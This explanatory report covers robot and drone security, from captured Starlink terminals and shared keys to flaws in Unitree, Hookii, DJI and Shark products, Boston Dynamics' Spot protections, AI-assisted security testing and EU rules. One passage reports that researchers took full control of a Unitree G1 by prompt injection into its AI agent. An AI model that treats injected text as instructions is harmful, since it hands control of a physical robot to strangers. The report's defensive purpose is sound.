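Russia's easiest way around the rule was to find a Ukrainian willing to register a terminal. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, reported arresting a deserter who had registered one for Russian handlers and used an acquaintance to register another without her knowledge. He planned to recruit 20 more people. Ukrainian officials also alleged that Russian soldiers were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals.

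A Ukrainian cyber unit exploited the demand by offering Russian soldiers a fake registration service. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) reports the unit's claim that it collected $5,870 in payments and the details of 2,420 terminals, including their precise locations. The unit is the only source for these figures. The trick would work on honest users too. After any large revocation, an owner should expect impostors to offer help reconnecting, and should tell staff in advance where to find the real service.

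In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian drone with a working Starlink terminal. Beskrestnov said an inspection showed that the terminal had previously been on a Ukrainian drone. Militarnyi's *Active Starlink Terminals Reach the Russian Military Despite Blocking* reports that he advised units to ask for a terminal to be deactivated if they cannot recover it.

The Russian unit used a captured terminal that still had service, so it apparently did not have to extract a key or register anything. A drone's crew usually knows within minutes that it has lost the aircraft, but someone still has to report the terminal and get it removed from the list. Approving each terminal for one mission at a time would be safer for units that lose drones every day.

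### Has one captured military robot compromised others?

No public case shows that an adversary used the contents of one captured military robot to take control of others or read their messages. The closest case is the Starlink terminal from the Ukrainian drone, which gave a captor working access to the owner's network, apparently because the owner had not cancelled its service. There is no sign that it exposed any other Ukrainian terminal.

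When a capture did affect many units, it was because the adversary learned something from the hardware. Shahed debris drew attention to the drones' shared dependence on satellite terminals, and Ukraine and SpaceX later cut off thousands of those terminals. The American copy of the Shahed shows that engineers can turn a foreign design into a usable weapon. Giving every drone its own key doesn't prevent either kind of loss.

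The lack of a public case is fairly weak evidence that none has occurred. Iran gains prestige by showing off a captured submarine, but a captor who could read an enemy's messages would want to keep quiet, because an announcement would prompt the enemy to change its keys. The owner also has reasons to stay silent, because confirming that a key was on board tells the captor what to look for, and announcing that every vehicle needs new keys reveals how many were at risk.

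Outsiders who saw the effects of such an attack would have trouble recognising it. If ten drones crashed a week after the enemy captured an eleventh, the cause might be a stolen key, but jamming or a faulty update could produce the same result. To find the cause, investigators would need the drones' logs and a record of which keys each one held, and armies rarely publish either. The full American review of the EP-3's losses became public only because of a leak, 16 years after the aircraft landed on Hainan.

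## Commercial and industrial robots, 2017 to 2026

Security researchers who buy commercial robots usually publish what they find, while armies rarely publish what a captor learned from a lost machine. In 2017 IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, UBTECH, Rethink Robotics and Universal Robots, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. They included network services that needed no login, unencrypted messages and unsigned software updates. The firm also broke into industrial "cobots", robot arms that work beside people. In 2018 it infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with experimental ransomware that blocked a factory reset.

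IOActive looked back at this work in April 2026, after the joint tests of the Hookii mower, a HOBOT window cleaner and a Hypershell exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. The testers rated 30 of the 38 vulnerabilities critical or high. None of the three products had the basic protections IOActive had recommended nine years earlier.

Manufacturers' responses to vulnerability reports hardly improved between 2017 and 2026. IOActive contacted six companies in 2017, and four replied. Two promised fixes that they never delivered, and one flaw was patched more than a year later. In 2026 Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

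IOActive, which sells security assessments, compared three consumer gadgets with a larger group that included professional machines. The comparison shows that a company can still sell a robot without these protections, but not that the whole industry has failed to improve. Boston Dynamics, for example, has done much more.

### What a thief gets from a Spot

Spot is a four-legged robot that companies use for jobs such as inspecting factories. *Spot and Site Hub Security*, a 2024 white paper from its maker, Boston Dynamics, describes how the robot is protected. A Site Hub is a server that a customer keeps on its own premises to work with its Spots. The paper is the company's own account and covers software release 4.0, so later releases may differ. It is detailed enough to show what someone who stole a Spot could and couldn't use elsewhere, if the design works as described.

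| Item | How Boston Dynamics separates it | What one stolen Spot could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Each robot generates its own disk key during manufacture, and the company keeps no copy | That robot's data |
| Login tokens | Each robot signs its own tokens and accepts no others | Access to that robot |
| Spot's own Wi-Fi network | Each robot leaves the factory with a different password | That robot's network |
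| Maker's service access | Each robot needs different credentials | Access to that robot |
| Software updates | The robot holds only the public key that checks them | Nothing that can sign an update |

Spot uses its TPM to unlock the disk without a person present, as robot 217 does.

A maker that can log in to every robot is a tempting target. An employee who needs to repair a Spot remotely must go through an HSM, which checks that the employee is allowed to do so, records the employee's name and the robot, and issues a certificate that soon expires. Customers can also block the service connection on their own network without affecting the robot's normal work. An intruder who took over the HSM's access rules could still reach many robots, but a thief who opened one Spot would find no master login inside.

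#### What Boston Dynamics doesn't promise

Boston Dynamics designed Spot to resist attackers on the network and most attackers who have the robot only briefly or can touch only its exterior. The company concedes that someone with indefinite access to a stolen Spot might find new ways to reach its data. It adds that Spot can't prevent its own theft, and advises customers to plan their own physical security.

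This is a sensible promise for a mobile robot, and much the same as the one Starlink makes for its terminals. If a laboratory opens a Spot after six months, the main remaining danger to other Spots is a software flaw they all share.

All Spots may also share some secrets. Boston Dynamics encrypts its update files to hide their contents, and every robot must have a key to decrypt them. The company also describes one key for the software in Spot's programmable chips, so that key may be the same in every robot. An attacker could not sign an update with either key.

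#### What the customer can undo

A customer can recreate a shared secret by giving every Spot the same administrator password. Spot limits login attempts to six a minute for each account and stores passwords in a form that makes guessing slow, but these measures don't help if a technician has written the password on a label. A customer who connects 20 Spots to the factory's Wi-Fi with one password has to change it everywhere after a theft. Spot also supports business Wi-Fi systems that can give each robot its own login, in which case the customer only has to cancel the stolen robot's.

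Equipment that customers attach to Spot is another weak point. A firewall protects the robot from these attachments, but nothing separates the attachments from each other. Boston Dynamics advises attachment makers to give each unit a different random password. An administrator has to approve a new attachment before Spot accepts it, and the attachment then receives a token that lasts 12 hours.

Customers also decide when to install updates, which they upload to each robot. They always know which version is running, and there is no update network for an attacker to take over. The disadvantage is that if researchers publish a flaw common to all Spots, each robot stays vulnerable until its own administrator updates it.

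### One secret in many robots

Unitree sells robots to laboratories, companies and hobbyists at much lower prices than many of its rivals. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that its Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids protected their Bluetooth set-up messages with the same hard-coded key. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, all four models shared software with a flaw that could give an attacker full control.

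IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the researchers considered the attack "wormable", meaning one infected robot could infect others nearby. As with the Hue lamps, separate keys would have made the attack harder to spread but would not have removed the underlying flaw.

According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, Unitree told the researchers who reported the flaws that a fix would require complete revisions of its systems and take quarters or years. Communication dwindled over the summer, and Unitree stopped replying in September. The researchers then published their findings while no patch was available.

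Hookii's shared login let the 2026 testers get from one mower to the company's message server, and from there to 267 robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at the Spanish firm Alias Robotics wrote about these tests with IOActive in *Cybersecurity AI*, a March 2026 paper. They reported that the mower stored more than 8.4 gigabytes of data, including camera images and a detailed 3D map of the owner's property. It also sent its position to the server every 30 seconds without encryption. Anyone on the local network could get full access to all this through a debugging service with no password, so a thief wouldn't have needed to open the case.

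The server's records showed that an unidentified outside computer had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. It may have belonged to an employee or a contractor, but the server had a default administrator password, so Hookii could hardly rule out an intruder. The paper reports no fix from Hookii.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request official catalogue numbers for the 38 vulnerabilities, arguing that the numbering system does little to get products fixed. That may be true of makers who ignore reports, but without the numbers, a company that checks the catalogue before buying 50 mowers may find nothing about this problem.

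A Wi-Fi password can also become a shared secret when robots have no login. The Vision 60, a Ghost Robotics robot dog that armed forces use, let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi steer it and watch its cameras. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported this in December 2026, citing a Spanish government advisory that listed no fix. If an owner gives two of these robots the same Wi-Fi password, a thief who learns it from one could control the other when within its Wi-Fi range.

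### Servers that did not check who owned what

DJI and SharkNinja gave each vacuum its own credential but let it access other people's vacuums. Lichtenberg reports that the token from Azdoufal's DJI Romo could be used to view live camera feeds from nearly 7,000 vacuums, switch on their microphones and produce floor plans of their owners' homes. DJI fixed the problem with automatic patches, according to Tatar's *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (2026).

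Shark's case suggests that a later change can remove a safe rule. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* reports that an older software version on another Shark vacuum had stricter permissions. The weak rule may therefore have arrived when SharkNinja changed how it set up new machines. A tester who checked only the older vacuum would have found nothing wrong, so a company should repeat this test whenever it changes how robots get their credentials.

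Amazon's network also limited the damage, more or less by accident. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that Amazon keeps its 39 cloud regions completely isolated from each other, so a stolen certificate worked only in its own region. A fleet owner can do this deliberately by dividing 5,000 robots evenly among ten separate servers, so that a mistake in the permissions would expose 500 robots to a thief instead of all 5,000.

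#### Separate keys that were easy to obtain

The G1 attack of August 2026 was different because every robot had its own key. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how a G1 sent its key to any nearby device that requested it, encrypted so that only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. The owner's phone app forwarded the encrypted key to the cloud service, which returned it decrypted.

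The private key that decrypted everything stayed on Unitree's servers, where a person who captured a robot couldn't reach it. This could have worked well, but the service never checked whether the person making a request owned the robot.

Other makers have made related mistakes:

- **Hypershell.** Its server gave an exoskeleton's pairing secret to any logged-in user who asked about that device.
- **Ecovacs.** CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a US government advisory, says that anyone could easily work out a vacuum's Wi-Fi key from its serial number. The keys differed from one vacuum to the next, but a serial number is no secret.

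Both products would pass a test that only checked that two units have different keys. A better test is to give an engineer one unit, an ordinary customer account, and everything printed on a second unit, then see whether they can get the second unit's key.

### From one G1 to the next

Olivier Laflamme spent about three months working on the G1, which costs around $20,000 and weighs about 40 kilograms. He tested only two robots, which isn't enough to show how far an infection would spread through a warehouse. Bluetooth's short range would slow the spread among robots that rarely meet, but it would give little protection in a laboratory where 30 of them charge side by side.

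Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. It added the ownership check within about two months, and Laflamme praised the company's security team. Paganini puts Laflamme's reward at $5,000, while Modern Robotics & A.I. reports $6,700.

| Problem | Status |
|---|---|
| Cloud service releases keys to people who don't own the robot | Fixed in July 2026 |
| Owners can recover their own robot's key | Still possible on 27 August |
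| Bluetooth and other software flaws on the robot | Reportedly fixed by the update of 1 September, which Laflamme has not checked |

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists software versions up to 1.5.2 as affected and rates the Bluetooth flaw as high severity. The 1 September update, version 1.5.5.0, protects robots only after their owners install it.

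The problem in the second row, which The Hacker News reported, matters more for a fleet than for a household. If a company links 50 robots to one account, somebody who steals that account's password could presumably still obtain all 50 keys. The company could divide the robots among several accounts and keep those passwords off the robots.

A few months earlier, at a 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao had described a different cloud flaw, through which they could take over any G1 connected to the internet. According to their abstract, they also gained full control by prompt injection, that is, by feeding the robot's AI agent text that it wrongly treated as instructions. Separate keys don't prevent that kind of attack, because the robot's own software carries it out.

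#### Is Unitree's security good or bad?

Mayoral-Vilches studied the G1 in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) and found both sophisticated defences and critical vulnerabilities. The robot encrypted its configuration in two layers, but with fixed keys that let an outsider decrypt it. It also continually sent audio, video and movement data to outside servers without the owner's explicit consent. Yet his group called the G1's security architecture the most mature it had seen in a commercial robot.

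These judgements are compatible because the comparison was with other commercial robots. A company that builds two layers of encryption has put in more effort than one that leaves a debugging service open, even if it uses the same keys on every robot. For a fleet owner, the maker's effort matters less than whether one robot's secrets work on another.

Unitree's updates have a similar weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that an attacker could decrypt them using available key material, and that this seemed to affect the company's whole range in February 2026. An attacker could alter an update and a robot would accept it. At that time there was no publicly documented way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge. As with the Hue lamps, signing the updates would solve the problem.

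### How AI assistants shortened the work

Getting from one Hookii mower to 267 robots required understanding the mower's operating system, its robot software, the message server and the maker's database, and few people know all four well. CAI, an AI agent developed by Alias Robotics, could move between them without stopping to learn each one. It identified the mower's open services, recognised the login stored on it and worked out what else that login gave access to. Human operators guided the agent and stepped in when it reached the makers' servers.

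*Cybersecurity AI* reports a total of about 7 hours for the three products, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. That is nearly five times as fast, but neither figure comes from a controlled test, and the paper's lead authors work for the company that makes the agent. The paper also reports that an outside human team assessed the Hypershell in about five hours, with similar results. Products this weak were never very hard to attack, so the larger change is probably that a person without robotics experience can now do the work.

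IAPP reports that Azdoufal used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Such reverse engineering is usually slow and takes skill. He was already a software engineer, and nobody measured how much time the assistant saved. But he wasn't looking for a security flaw, and a maker can no longer assume that only specialists will examine its private protocols.

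All these products lacked basic protections, but there is now some evidence about better-designed systems too. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic described how its Claude models had found a flaw, which now has a patch, in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design. This means that AI can find mistakes in the kind of component that other protections depend on, though finding a design flaw is not the same as extracting a key from a finished chip. Makers can use the same tools before they sell their products.

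#### Why cheaper research threatens shared secrets most

Suppose again that an attack costs €100,000 to research and €500 for each extraction, and that access to one robot is worth €300. If all the robots share a key, the thief needs just one extraction and breaks even with a fleet of 335 robots:

(100,000 + 500) / 300 = 335.

If AI makes the research five times cheaper, the cost falls to €20,000 and the attack pays off for any fleet of 69 robots or more, including many small fleets that weren't worth attacking before.

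If each robot has its own key, the thief still loses €200 per robot unless extracting a key also becomes cheaper, and extraction requires someone to obtain each robot and work on it. AI therefore makes separate keys more valuable, provided that no server exposes them.

### What the rules require, and from when

Three sets of rules are especially relevant to robots sold in Europe. They differ in which robots they cover and whether companies must follow them.

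**ISO 10218:2025** is the international safety standard for industrial robots, with one part for robot makers and another for the companies that install the robots. The 2025 edition, the first full revision since 2011, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could make a robot unsafe. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It excludes household products and military robots, so it doesn't apply to the mower or the vacuums. It is designed mainly for robot arms and the areas around them, so it would suit the cobots that IOActive broke into in 2017 but fits a walking humanoid poorly.

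The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. Makers must also protect safety-related software from corruption, and the machine must record changes to it. The regulation addresses physical danger, so it does not cover a stolen floor plan. It also excludes ordinary household appliances such as vacuum cleaners, which other EU laws cover, but it probably applies to robotic mowers.

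**The EU Cyber Resilience Act** covers most products with a digital connection, including home and factory robots. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers must control access, choose secure default settings, protect stored data, reduce the impact of incidents and fix vulnerabilities without delay. The Act also covers a maker's own cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, which matters here because DJI's and SharkNinja's mistakes were on their servers. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

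One duty under the Act already took effect, on 11 September 2026. Makers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The duty covers products already on sale, but it wouldn't normally apply when a researcher tests only their own robots, as tokay0 did.

#### Testing the failures

No court or regulator has applied the new requirements to these cases. The table gives a reasonable reading of how each case would be judged if it happened after both laws apply in full.

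| Case | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's shared Bluetooth key, 2025 | Fails on access control, and on speed if a fix takes years | Probably fails, since a stranger could control a heavy robot |
| Hookii's shared login | Fails on access control and default settings | Probably fails, since a stranger could command a mower |
| DJI Romo and Shark servers | Fail on access control | Does not apply |
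| G1 keys released by the cloud, 2026 | Fails on access control, though Unitree fixed the server quickly | Probably fails |
| Hypershell's refusal to take reports | Fails, since makers must accept and handle them | Does not cover this |
| A laboratory opens one Spot after months | Probably passes if the harm stays with that robot | Probably passes |

The Cyber Resilience Act would cover most of these failures, but mainly through general requirements. It doesn't explicitly require each robot to have its own key, whereas ETSI's consumer standard does for the most important uses. The Act requires protection suited to the risk, so a maker could try to argue that a shared key is good enough for a cheap mower, though that should be hard to argue successfully after the Hookii case.

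Since 1 August 2025, EU rules on radio equipment have required many internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data. Makers can show compliance by following the EN 18031 standard, under which preinstalled secret keys should be practically unique to each device, with a few exceptions. A login shared by every Hookii mower would be hard to reconcile with that standard. But the rules concern the device itself, and it is less clear whether they cover a faulty permission on a maker's server.

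None of the three sets of rules says how long a robot must resist an attacker who has physical possession of it. That is probably right, since a fixed number of hours would soon be out of date and a hospital robot needs more protection than a toy. But it leaves buyers to ask what else a thief could access with the robot's secrets, which is the most important question after a theft.

The Act's main duties also don't apply to individual robots sold before 11 December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them later. A company that buys 500 robots in 2026 and runs them for eight years will therefore have to get these protections through its purchase contract. The United States took a blunter approach in July 2026 with a ban (Christoffel, 2026, *Almost all future robot vacuums were just banned by the US government*), but it didn't cover existing models either.
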